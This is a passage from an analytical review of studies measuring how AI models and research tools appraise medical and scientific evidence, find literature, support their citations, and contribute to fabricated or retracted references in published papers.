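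DeepSeek V3 did best, matching the reviewers on 62% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 matched them on 60%. All 24 models got 53 of the questions wrong. One of these asked about schoolchildren and staff who had been in contact with someone with COVID-19:

- **Question:** Is the rate of any PCR-positive infection higher, lower or the same with test-based attendance as with ten days of self-isolation?
- **Source supplied:** the full text of one trial in schools.
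- **DeepSeek V3's answer:** "no difference", based on a rate ratio of 0.96 with a confidence interval from 0.75 to 1.22.
- **Cochrane's answer:** "uncertain effect", because PCR data on staff were missing for 24% of the control schools and 17% of the others, and because the confidence interval was wide.

The interval DeepSeek quoted is compatible with anything from 25% fewer infections to 22% more, so it can't establish that the rates were the same. The figures also covered only infections with symptoms, while the question was about all infections. A reader who checked the reference would find the numbers in the paper and might miss both errors.

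Every model got another question wrong because of a flaw in the source paper's own analysis. The paper reported a trial in people with Parkinson's disease, in which fatigue fell significantly with the drug methylphenidate but not significantly with a placebo. DeepSeek concluded that the drug reduced fatigue. The Cochrane reviewers compared the improvements in the two groups directly and found no difference.

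The models' accuracy rose with the certainty that reviewers had assigned to the evidence, and it was lowest when the right answer was "uncertain effect". Polzak and colleagues attribute this to a lack of scepticism towards low-quality findings. However, the two results overlap, because reviewers mostly choose "uncertain effect" when the evidence is poor. A model that seldom chooses this answer will score poorly on such evidence even if it can recognise a bad study. Either way, users get a firm answer where the reviewers saw no basis for one.

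The study also found that DeepSeek V3 was right on 92% of questions when every source agreed with the reviewers, but on only 41% when none did. Part of this gap shows only that the model gave consistent answers, because the study had used DeepSeek V3 itself, with one source at a time, to decide which sources agreed.

DeepSeek sometimes identified limited evidence. It was the only model to answer "uncertain effect" about a trial with 87 infants and two cases of a serious bowel disease, citing the small numbers.

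Newer tests include the search step, which makes them more realistic but makes the cause of an error harder to identify. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) compared systems' answers with more than 9,000 Cochrane reviews and blocked access to the reviews themselves. The best system, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, scored 0.337 out of 1 on a measure that combines how many of its facts the review supports with how many of the review's facts it covers. A true statement that the review doesn't mention also lowers the score, so 0.337 doesn't mean that two thirds of the system's answers were false. Its errors could have come from missing important papers or from misjudging the ones it found.

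Consumer tools, including Google's AI Overview and OpenEvidence, scored only 0.361 to 0.522 even though they could find the reviews. Failure to find the underlying studies is a less likely explanation for these scores, since the tools only needed to repeat the reviewers' conclusion. *EvidenceAgentBench* (November 2026) uses reviews published since July, which newer models are less likely to have seen in training. Its AI judges haven't yet been compared with physicians.

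### Summaries that broaden a study's claims

Even a sound study becomes poor evidence for a conclusion if a summary claims more than the study found. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for three changes:

- a result about particular participants became a statement about a whole group;
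- a result in the past tense moved to the present tense;
- a description became a recommendation.

The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts gained a broad conclusion that the original did not have. Twenty of the originals already had one, so the highest possible count was 80. The researchers tested these newer models in March 2025 with up to three prompts.

| Model | Simple request | "Step by step" | "Do not introduce any inaccuracies" |
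|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71 | 57 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 58 | 61 |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 51 | 67 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 26 | 8 |

Some of these changes matter more than others. One abstract reported that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group and left out the doses and the time limit. But the count also includes summaries that only changed "was associated" to "is associated", and the study didn't assess whether the evidence justified the broader wording. The table therefore shows how often summaries departed from the abstracts' cautious wording, which happened more often than they misled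 readers.

Chauhan based the amplification index's multiplier for generation on this study's comparison with human summaries. For 100 medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in those written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. Odds ratios exaggerate differences in likelihood when an outcome is common, so the phrase often used to report this result, "nearly five times as likely", could overstate the difference. If a third of the human summaries had a broad conclusion, for example, about 71% of the models' summaries would, or roughly twice as many. The human writers were also specialists writing for other specialists, and university press offices might well draw broad conclusions more often.

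If an assistant broadens a paper's claim while summarizing it, the writing model receives a general statement that contains little reason for doubt. *Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests that training models to trust scientific sources, in order to protect against misinformation, may also make them overrate scientific claims. This explanation is plausible but untested.

### Instructions, training and labels

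In the study by Peters and Chin-Yee, telling models not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the overall odds of a broad conclusion. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception, broadening 8 summaries with the instruction and 14 without it. A temperature setting of zero, which makes a model's output less random, cut the odds by 76%, but most chatbots don't let users change the temperature.

In a more detailed instruction, Polzak and colleagues asked models to summarise each study's design and population, grade its evidence on a standard scale and then answer from the summaries. Accuracy still depended on the quality of the evidence, and DeepSeek V3's performance fell by nearly 20%. The experiment doesn't cleanly test appraisal, because the models answered without the papers and their summaries may have left out caveats they needed.

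Pradhan and Goley kept the sources and changed only the instructions. A general request to think critically had no meaningful effect. They also tried an instruction to check each source's statistics for consistency, and a checklist that named the exact flaws. The table shows reliance on sources with impossible statistics first, then on sources with valid ones.

| Model | No instruction | Check the statistics | Checklist of flaws |
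|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 / 0.68 | 0.43 / 0.63 | 0.28 / 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 / 0.72 | 0.49 / 0.55 | 0.19 / 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.29 / 0.43 | 0.26 / 0.54 |

Pradhan and Goley conclude that the instructions produced blanket scepticism, because the models that relied less on impossible statistics also relied less on valid ones. That seems too pessimistic for these three models. The instruction to check the statistics reduced Opus's reliance on the impossible numbers much more than its reliance on the valid ones, and the checklist did the same for GPT-5.4. But the checklist requires someone to know the flaw in advance. The instructions also worked poorly in smaller models, and the checklist made Qwen 32B rely more on the impossible statistics.

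Training has helped models handle irrelevant text more than prompting has. Amiraz and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 800 questions with highly distracting passages, which raised its accuracy on similar questions from 40% to 49%, compared with 47% after training on ordinary search results. Lee and colleagues found that rewarding models for picking out the useful information worked better than rewarding correct answers alone, while a prompt designed for long inputs rarely helped. Both methods teach a model to ignore passages that lack the answer, so they would not teach it to ignore the retracted corvanil trial, which does contain an answer.

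A label could give the model the missing reason without the model having to find the flaw itself. The evidence that labels work is indirect. GPT-4o mini gave lower scores to the two papers that Thelwall's team had entered with retraction notices, and Jinadu's team changed models' recommendations by swapping prestige labels. Those swapped labels were false, so a wrong retraction flag or an inflated quality rating could presumably mislead a model too.

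## Audits of AI literature reviews and research reports

In an audit, people put a question to a working tool and judge the references it returns. The judge may be the author of a published review, a single rater or another language model. Some audits compare the tool with human work, but hardly any run an ordinary search on the same question, so most can't show whether the tool amplifies weak work.

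### Papers the tools miss

*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five AI tools could find the peer-reviewed articles that contain the phrase "Spanish plume", the name of a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe. The answer key was a 2025 review by the meteorologist David Schultz and two colleagues, which covered the 102 such articles they had found. Because the phrase either appears in an article or doesn't, there is little room for dispute about which articles qualify. The researchers gave all five tools the same prompt in late July and early August 2026. They also ran two of the tools, Codex and Claude Code, with a university library login. These two are coding agents that run on the user's own computer.

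| Tool | Model | Articles found (of 102) | Found with library login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | 82 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | GPT-5.6 Sol | 40 | not tested |
| Gemini Deep Research | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 | not tested |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 79 |
| Claude web interface | Claude Opus 5 | 7 | not tested |

Gemini reported 35 articles but named only 16, so its true count may be higher. Without the login, the five tools together found 57.

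Claude Code's jump from 15 to 79 suggests that access mattered more than the model's ability. Some barriers had nothing to do with subscriptions. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free after a year, but its website blocked Claude Code's requests while allowing Codex's. Web of Science, which searches only titles, abstracts and keywords, returned 11 results for the phrase, compared with 183 from Google Scholar. The publisher Wiley offers articles that appeared in the magazine *Weather* before about 2005 only as scanned images, which a text search can't match. The tools found 78% of the articles from 2020 onwards but only 48% of those from 1995 to 2019.

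These barriers can also lead tools to cite weak sources. A tool that can open a flawed paper but not its refutation will cite the flawed paper, even if the model would be equally likely to cite either one if it could open both.

Each tool ran only once, and browser settings differed among the five. The human review is also the answer key, so it scores 100% by definition. Most of the missed articles hardly mattered, because 84 of the 102 mention the plume only in passing. Of the 18 that discuss it in any depth, the tools found between 4 and 12.

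*TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on a larger scale, giving seven deep research agents the topics of 72 highly cited surveys of research on language models. The answer key for each topic was the papers categorized in the survey, about 53 per survey. OpenAI's o3 found 20.9% of these papers, Gemini 15.2% and Grok 12.8%, while Perplexity, DeepSeek, Qwen and Doubao each found less than 7%. In a retest with three newer agents and a more neutral description of each topic, the best agent found 25.1%.

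### How list length and the answer key change the result

o3's recall was only 21% partly because its lists were short. It found about 11 of the 53 papers in the answer key per survey, and 29% of the papers it listed were in the key, so a typical list had roughly 38 papers. Even if all 38 had been in the key, recall would have been only 72%.

Longer lists find few extra relevant papers for their length. Zhang and colleagues report that the newer agents raised recall mainly by listing more papers, which lowered their precision. No agent in the retest had an F1 score above 19.7%, so the agent with 25.1% recall can't have had a precision above about 16%. If the retest's answer keys also averaged 53 papers, that agent listed at least 80 papers to find 13. Its list would then be more than twice as long as o3's but contain only about two more relevant papers. Sahu and colleagues needed 10,000 papers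 per query to reach over 80% recall.

The choice of answer key has an even larger effect. Zhang and colleagues take the low precision as a sign that peripheral papers dominated the agents' lists, but judging whether the extra papers are relevant requires reading them.

*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (Hell, Vovk and colleagues, 2026) tested the references that three AI tools gave for eight research projects. Each project had one expert, a graduate student or postdoc working on the topic, who chose up to 50 important references. In mid-2025, other students gave the tools short descriptions of the projects. The experts then marked which of the tools' references were irrelevant to their project.

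| References | ChatGPT-4o | ChatGPT Deep Research | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed by the tool | 219 | 157 | 325 |
| Also chosen by the expert | 17 | 18 | 11 |
| Relevant, but not chosen by the expert | 118 | 119 | 157 |
| Irrelevant | 84 (38%) | 20 (13%) | 157 (48%) |

ChatGPT Deep Research has a precision of 11% when measured against the experts' own lists, but 87% when the same experts judge the relevance of each paper. A benchmark that uses only a reference list, as TaxoBench does, can therefore make a fairly good list look almost worthless. The relevance judgments also separate the tools better. Gemini and ChatGPT Deep Research differ by 35 percentage points on the relevance judgments, but by only 8 when measured against the experts' lists.

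The study reports lower shares of irrelevant references (21%, 6% and 31%) because it counts them as a percentage of a combined list that includes papers only the experts chose. The higher percentages in the table are the relevant ones for a user, who sees only the tool's list.

The overlap between the experts' and the tools' references is small partly because a paper counted as shared only if both had put it in the same category, such as "review" or "recent". The tools' searches also stayed close to the keywords in the project description, while the experts included foundational work and papers from neighbouring fields. The experts didn't judge the relevance of one another's references, so the study has no human figure to compare with the tools' irrelevant share of 13% to 48%.

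Hell and colleagues repeated one project in July 2026 with ChatGPT Pro 5.5. It listed 44 papers, all with correct details, whereas 64% of the references they had checked from the 2025 tools had at least one wrong detail. Only four of the 44 were among the expert's 14 choices, the same number as for ChatGPT-4o. The retest did not assess whether the papers were relevant, so it can't show whether newer models cite fewer irrelevant ones.

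### Off-topic papers and passing mentions

Two tools returned a much higher share of irrelevant papers in a test that used a single psychology question. In *Useful for Exploration, Risky for Precision*, Dathe, Hoffmann and Mangold (2026) asked five tools whether emotional contagion, the tendency to catch other people's feelings, works differently in people with borderline personality disorder. One rater with a bachelor's degree in sociology judged the sources between November 2025 and January 2026. To count as usable, a source had to exist, appear in a peer-reviewed scientific journal or conference, and score at least 3 out of 5 for relevance to the question.

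| Tool | Sources without duplicates | Scientific | Usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| You.com | 23 | 19 | 19 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5, Deep Research) | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Perplexity | 68 | 63 | 15 |
| Consensus | 50 | 50 | 14 |

The fifth tool, DeepSeek, gave an answer without sources.

The numbers for Perplexity and Consensus are low mainly because the rejected sources were off topic, not because they were unscientific. All 50 of the Consensus sources were scientific, but 36 didn't fit the question. Only five of Perplexity's 53 unusable sources were unscientific.

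List length probably matters here too. The team's manual search had found 38 relevant publications. If that set was nearly complete, a list of 50 had to include at least a dozen papers that didn't fit. Consensus also ended with 50 papers in the Deep Search run that Tay recorded, so it may be set to return a fixed number even when there are fewer relevant papers.

These figures come from one question and one rater, so they are a poor basis for ranking tools. The lists also changed when Dathe and colleagues asked the question again in a new chat. Of all the papers that appeared in either list, only 12% appeared in both for Perplexity, and 28% for Consensus. The researchers did not run an ordinary search for comparison.

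Passing mentions are harder to detect than off-topic papers because they contain the right words. In a second test on the Spanish plume, Al Kalbani and colleagues gave three tools the full text of all 102 articles and asked what role the term played in each. Codex, Claude Code and Google's NotebookLM all recognised the 18 articles that discuss the plume in depth. But Codex also classed 66 of the 84 passing mentions as in-depth discussions, NotebookLM 65 and Claude Code 34.

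When Codex called an article substantial, it was right 21% of the time, compared with 35% for Claude Code. A tool that called every article substantial would be right 18% of the time, so Codex's label carried almost no information. The study treats the human verdicts from the published review as correct, although the line between a short discussion and a passing mention is partly subjective.

The tools did better when they wrote reviews of the same articles. Passing mentions made up 82% of the collection but 52% of the articles that Codex cited, 61% of those NotebookLM cited and 77% of those Claude Code cited. All three favoured the substantial articles somewhat, perhaps because the prompt told them to give more weight to analytical studies. Only Claude Code cited all 18 substantial articles, but it cited 79 articles in total.

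One AI review also repeated a mistake from several published articles by calling the plume moist. Under the original 1968 definition, the plume is warm, dry air lying above a moist layer. Checking the review's sentence against one of the mistaken articles would not reveal the error. Two specialists in severe storms found it when they read the reviews without knowing which tool had written them.

### Unvetted, predatory and AI-written sources

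Dathe and colleagues note that some sources in their audit came from predatory journals, but they don't say how many. When judging whether a source was usable, they accepted the journal's peer review without separately checking for predatory publishers, so they may have counted a few of these papers as usable.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) mainly tested whether cited links exist, using questions written by experts in 32 fields. GPT-5.1 with web search gave 46 links per question, and 18% of them led to the discussion site Reddit. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share was below 1%. Nobody has vetted what a Reddit thread says, though it may discuss a good paper. The difference between the models suggests that the choice of search provider or the design of the tool can affect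 which sources are cited as much as what is on the web does.

AI-written pages are another kind of unvetted source. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about health, politics and the environment. Most of the questions came from users of AI search tools and the rest from users of a climate chatbot. The four tools cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers could extract text from 19,154 of them, and Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged about 16% of these as AI-generated. The share flagged was 28% for Copilot, 15% for Gemini, 9% for Perplexity and 7% for ChatGPT.

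The true share could be higher. Pangram made no mistakes on 200 texts by people and 200 by recent models, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as AI-written. If it missed the same proportion of the AI-written pages among those cited, the share would be about 23%.

However, no one checked whether the flagged pages were wrong, and AI-written text isn't necessarily bad. Some of the pages were in PubMed Central, the US government's archive of biomedical papers, so they may be journal articles whose authors used a language model to write up real data. The 28 flagged pages from factually.co look less reliable. That site describes itself as an AI-powered research tool and warns that accuracy is hard. An AI search tool that cites it is presenting another AI system's answer as evidence for its own.

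The audit also has no baseline, because Allaham and Diakopoulos didn't run the questions through an ordinary search engine. A search engine might have returned a similar share of AI-written pages, so the 16% is evidence that the tools pass such pages on, but not that they return more of them than a search engine would.

### A contrary result for Google's AI Overviews

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* is the only one of these audits that compared AI summaries with ordinary search results for the same queries. It rated the summaries' sources as more credible than the first-page links (0.73 against 0.61). The study ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026, and 7,583 of them produced a summary. The credibility scores came from an existing index that combines several ratings of news websites, so nobody judged the cited pages themselves.

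The index covered only 60% of the links in the summaries and 49% of those on the first page. Most of the unscored links led to social platforms and companies' own websites. Their quality could differ between the two groups in either direction, but to cancel the result, the unscored links in the summaries would have to score considerably lower than those on the first page. If the unscored first-page links averaged 0.5, for example, those in the summaries would have to average about 0.28.

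It is less clear whether the result applies to scientific questions. Half of the searches were about sports, and only 74 of the summaries were about health. The summaries also scored better on science, at 0.77 against 0.63, but a trending search about a rocket launch is not much like a question about a drug. An earlier study by Aral and colleagues found that Google's summaries cited less credible sources than ordinary search did. That study used broad categories of credibility instead of continuous scores, and a fixed set of queries from before the summaries reached their current scale, so its method or its date could explain the disagreement.

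About 30% of the websites cited in Google's summaries did not appear on the first page of results for the same search. Because of this difference, a future change in how Google selects sources for the summaries could make them better or worse than ordinary search.

### Fringe claims and debated questions

None of these audits counted fringe papers, and their measures would mostly miss them. A fringe paper in a peer-reviewed journal counts as usable if it fits the question, gets the same credibility score as the rest of the publisher's website, and passes an AI detector if a person wrote it.

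DeepTRACE (2025), an audit by Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, tested AI search engines and deep research systems on 303 questions, many of them about debated subjects. A language model scored the answers on eight measures covering balance, confidence, relevance and the use of sources. On the debated questions, the systems often gave confident, one-sided answers. Their deep research versions were less overconfident but still mostly one-sided.

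One-sidedness is a fault when informed people disagree, as they do about many policies. But an answer that gives equal weight to the cases for and against a link between vaccines and autism creates false balance, because the claim of a link is fringe. A measure that scores answers higher for including both sides would rank this answer above one that correctly reported the evidence. To test for false balance, auditors would need questions on which specialists largely agree, and would have to measure how much space and support each answer gives the rejected view. They could then compare the share of fringe sources in each answer's references with the share in ordinary search results.

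The Spanish plume reviews instead overstated agreement. Although the prompt told the tools not to call anything a consensus unless the articles demonstrated one, NotebookLM's review claimed "absolute consensus" on one point. One of the specialists noted that all three tools used unusually confident language in the part about areas of agreement. A tool that overstates agreement would hide well-founded minority views as easily as fringe ones.

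### Sentences that their sources do not support

In deep research reports, a fifth to a third of the cited claims typically lack support in the pages they cite. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li et al., 2026) measured this for four systems from OpenAI, Perplexity, LangChain and the open-source project DR Tulu, on three sets of research questions. In the first drafts, the cited pages supported 63% to 83% of the claims that had a citation, but only 29% to 65% of all claims, with or without a citation. A language model judged whether claims were supported, and the study had no human-written reports for comparison.

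The citations usually got worse when the user asked for changes. A request to reflect on the report and revise it lowered the share of cited claims that were supported by 2 to 10 percentage points for three systems. For Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research, the share fell by 56 to 67 points, to between 8% and 16%. Requests about format alone, such as adding bullet points, lowered the share for OpenAI's system by 9 to 20 points, although DR Tulu gained a point on one set of questions. Someone who checks the citations in a first draft and then asks for a tidier version needs to check them again.

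Google's AI Overviews did better, with 11% of 98,020 claims unsupported. In 4% of the claims, the cited pages contradicted the summary or one another, and in 7% they didn't address the point. But this test was more lenient, because a claim passed if any page cited in the summary supported it. Many of the searches were also for simple facts, such as the time of a broadcast. Here too, a language model judged the claims, and its verdicts matched human ones on 98 of the 100 claims the researchers checked.

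A source's credibility was also largely unrelated to whether it supported the sentence that cited it. A tool that filtered out weak sources could therefore still misreport the credible ones.

In its review of the Spanish plume, NotebookLM used two direct quotations and got both references wrong. It attributed one to a 2024 article that doesn't contain the sentence, which came from a referee's comment on the article's manuscript. Claude Code quoted much more often, and every quotation that the specialists checked was accurate.

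### Tracing citation errors to a single agent

A deep research system usually divides the work among several agents, which are language models with separate instructions. A searcher condenses the pages it finds, a researcher writes notes from several of them, and an orchestrator assembles the report. Hirsch and colleagues traced unsupported sentences through three open-source systems that held the top places on a public ranking in May 2026. For 20 research questions, the table gives the share of sampled sentences or extracts in which each agent made a new mistake.

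| Agent | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher, one document at a time | 4% | 1% to 6% | 15% |
| Searcher, several documents | 62% | n/a | n/a |
| Researcher | 71% | 47% | 50% |
| Reporter, which writes chapters | n/a | 62% | n/a |
| Orchestrator | 31% | 17% | 93% |

The agents were fairly reliable when condensing one document but much less so when combining several. Part of the difference may come from the models, since AI-Q and MS-Agent use weaker models for searching and note-taking than for the orchestrator. But AI-Q's searcher had an error rate of 4% for extracts from single pages and 62% for summaries of several, which suggests that combining sources is itself hard.

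The orchestrator introduced 85% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports, although it made mistakes less often than the researcher did. The orchestrator writes the final version, so all its mistakes reach the reader, while many of the researcher's notes never get into the report. Most of the orchestrator's errors were missing or incomplete citations for claims that its notes supported. About 30% were more serious, because nothing in its input fully supported the claim. MS-Agent sometimes cited its own internal notes, which readers can't check, instead of a document. TrajectoryKit, which runs on the small model gpt-oss-20b, often attributed invented statistics to real sources.

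Some errors started earlier and survived every later step. In one case, a searcher made up a claim, and the researcher and the orchestrator both passed it on unchanged, so checking the orchestrator alone would not have revealed the error.

Hirsch and colleagues then tried two fixes on AI-Q, each on the same 50 questions. One replaced the researcher's notes with extracts from the pages the notes cited. The other added a sentence to the orchestrator's prompt instructing it not to use uncited information.

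| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% ± 3.9 | 87.6% ± 3.0 |
| Extracts instead of notes | 69.7% ± 4.1 | 94.1% ± 2.0 |
| Instruction about citations | 69.6% ± 3.2 | 91.0% ± 2.3 |

The figures after ± are standard errors. Both fixes raised recall by about 5 percentage points, but a difference that size could easily be chance if the three results were independent. Using extracts raised precision by 6.5 points, which is more convincing. A language model's scores for the overall quality of the reports hardly changed with either fix. All three versions answered the same 50 questions, so comparing them question by question might have shown more clearly whether the gains in recall were real.

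## What bibliometric studies of published papers show

A reference suggested by an AI tool enters the scientific record only if an author publishes it. Bibliometric studies count what authors have published, so they can cover the years before and since language models appeared. In the earlier years, authors often cited retracted work and rarely mentioned the retraction.

### How human authors cite retracted papers

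Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, searched the open-access articles in PubMed Central for mentions of 7,813 retracted papers. Their copy of the archive was from May 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT. They counted a citation as post-retraction only if it appeared after the calendar year of the retraction, which gave citing authors some time to learn of the retraction. They used software to find word stems such as "retract" and "withdr" near each citation, as well as references to the retraction notice, and then checked the matches by hand.

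Hsiao and Schneider found that 722 (5.4%) of 13,252 mentions of papers after their retraction acknowledged the retraction. Most mentions were in introductions and discussions, as they had been before the retraction, so authors seem to have kept using the papers in the same way. Acknowledgment was more common in notorious cases. In an earlier study they cite, 72% of the citations to Wakefield's vaccine paper from 2011 to 2018 acknowledged the retraction.

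ChatGPT-4o did well by this standard in the stem-cell test, where most of its answers that used a retracted paper mentioned the retraction. But those papers were clearly labelled as retracted, and there is more reason to mention a retraction when answering a question about one paper than when citing it in passing.

A few retracted papers receive a large share of the citations made after retraction. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* reports that 212 of 397 randomly chosen retracted papers (53%) had at least one citation dated a year or more after retraction. The median was one such citation per paper, but a single paper received 637 of the 2,210 total.

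### What retracted trials did to medical reviews

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, measured how much retracted trials changed the results of meta-analyses. They found 1,330 retracted trials and 847 systematic reviews that had pooled data from at least one of them. They then excluded the retracted trials and recalculated 3,902 meta-analyses from these reviews.

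| Change after removing retracted trials | Meta-analyses (of 3,902) | Adjusted share |
|---|---|---|
| Effect changed direction | 392 | 8.4% |
| Statistical significance changed | 692 | 16.0% |
| Either of these | 866 | 20.6% |
| Both of these | 218 | 3.9% |
| Size of effect changed by more than half | 659 | 15.7% |

The adjusted shares differ from the raw percentages because they account for meta-analyses that come from the same review or include the same retracted trial.

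One review compared droperidol and granisetron, two drugs for nausea. Across all 19 trials, the risk of nausea was 36% higher with droperidol. When Xu and colleagues removed the retracted trials, only three remained, and those showed no clear difference.

Some changes in the table may have occurred because the meta-analyses had fewer trials, not because the retracted data were misleading. In the typical meta-analysis, about one trial in six was retracted, and removing even a sound trial from a small pool can change whether the result is statistically significant. Xu and colleagues didn't remove unretracted trials for comparison, so the share of changes due to bad data is unknown. The percentages apply only to meta-analyses that included a retracted trial.

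Of the 847 reviews, 324 (38%) were published after a journal had retracted at least one of their trials. The rest came out earlier, so their authors could not have known about the retractions. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that only 5% of systematic reviews were corrected after a retraction. AI assistants can still find and cite the uncorrected reviews.

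Xu and colleagues also found 157 guidelines that drew on the most distorted reviews, though this count doesn't show how many recommendations were wrong. For example, a guideline on nausea after surgery cites the droperidol review but doesn't use the affected comparison.

### Fabricated references in 2.5 million papers

The clearest change since language models came into use is a rise in references to papers that don't exist. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references from the preprint archives arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and from a random tenth of recent articles in PubMed Central. They checked each reference in up to four steps:

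1. Software extracted the title and looked for a similar one in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, which matched 95.1% of references.
2. GPT-4o-mini identified entries that were not academic references, and removing them left 2.33% unmatched.
3. A second attempt at extracting the titles, followed by another search, left 1.54%.
4. A Google Scholar search removed titles that had a matching record or that several other papers had cited.

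The last step is lenient, because an invented reference passes if enough authors have copied it. But some real references also fail all four steps because their titles are garbled or the databases have gaps. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the fairly stable rate of unmatched references from before language models as a baseline and counted the excess above it, rather than labeling individual references as fabricated.

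| Collection | Excess unmatched references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues estimated that there were 146,932 fabricated references in 2025 by assuming that the trends up to August continued until December. Nearly two thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, and the PubMed Central figure appears to be the result for the 10% sample multiplied by ten. They call the estimate conservative because their matching method allows for spelling and formatting errors. However, they also attribute the rise in the unmatched rate after 2022 to language models, even if other factors contributed to it.

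Language models are the most likely main cause of the fabricated references, because these were more common in fields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI-assisted writing (a correlation of 0.44). Individual papers showed the same pattern. The steepest rise in fabricated references began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the delay may reflect the arrival of AI search and research assistants.

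Fabricated references are most common in social science and computer science, and in papers by one author or a small team. They also come disproportionately from newer researchers. Last authors on arXiv papers with fabricated references had published 62% fewer papers by 2022 than last authors on comparable papers. In PubMed Central, they had published 27% fewer.

Fabricated references are spread across many papers, and most affected papers contain only a few among many real ones. The problem also extends beyond obscure journals. Rates were highest in the tenth of journals with the lowest impact and lowest in the top tenth, with no clear trend in between. Peer review caught few of the errors. When Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints to publication, 85% of the fabricated references remained in the published versions.

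### Why another audit found far fewer

Maxim Topaz and colleagues published a separate audit of PubMed Central as a letter in *The Lancet* in 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), they checked 97.1 million references in papers from January 2023 to February 2026 and found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers. The rate rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026.

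The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines* shows that these rates count references. The number of affected papers is lower because some contain several fabricated references. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in 2026, or about 36 per 10,000.

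The two audits report their results in different units, but converting them doesn't remove the gap.

| | Zhao and colleagues | Topaz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Three preprint archives and a tenth of PubMed Central | Open-access papers in PubMed Central |
| References tested | Academic references with a title | References with a PubMed identifier |
| What they counted | Excess over the earlier unmatched rate | Individual fabricated references |
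| Rate in PubMed Central | 0.27% of references (August 2025) | 51.3 per 10,000 papers (late 2025) |
| Same rate per 10,000 papers | About 1,400 | 51.3 |

The papers in Zhao's PubMed Central sample have about 51 references each, so 0.27% of references is about 1,400 references per 10,000 papers. That is roughly 27 times the rate Topaz and colleagues found in the same archive a few months later.

The most likely explanation is that the audit by Topaz's team relied on identifiers. The team looked up the identifier attached to each reference, compared the record with the title in the reference, and then searched four databases for the titles that didn't match. An invented paper has no PubMed identifier of its own, so this method could find a fabricated reference only if it carried another paper's identifier. According to Practical Neurology, the audit excluded references without identifiers,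 and its validation didn't measure how many fabricated references it missed. Of the references the audit flagged, 91% were flagged correctly.

The Lancet rate is therefore best read as a minimum. Zhao's rate could be too high if other kinds of unmatched reference also became more common, but the error would have to be very large for the two rates to agree. Both audits found that the sharpest rise began in mid-2024 and that most affected papers had only a few fabricated references.

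The Lancet audit could not establish what caused the rise. Topaz and colleagues list careless use of AI and paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts, as possible causes. In one suspicious pattern, the same two authors appeared on 11 papers in a single surgical journal, which together contained 15 fabricated references. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, according to the University of Eastern Finland, which took part in the audit.

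### Predatory journals in arXiv bibliographies

Weak sources that exist are harder to count than nonexistent ones, because someone first has to decide which ones are weak. Florath (2026) tried to count them in *Measuring Citations to Predatory Journals at Scale*, using 8.7 million references from 167,727 papers posted on arXiv in 2025. Florath's software looked up each cited journal or conference in nine lists of suspected predatory outlets, eight lists of recognised outlets and three databases whose data could count for or against an outlet.

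Under the strict measure, an outlet was predatory if it was on at least one predatory list and the evidence against it outweighed the evidence for it. By this measure, 0.051% of the references with a confident match were to predatory outlets, and 1.15% of papers cited at least one. The broad measure required only a match with one predatory list. By that measure, 0.068% of all references were to predatory outlets, and 2.82% of papers cited at least one.

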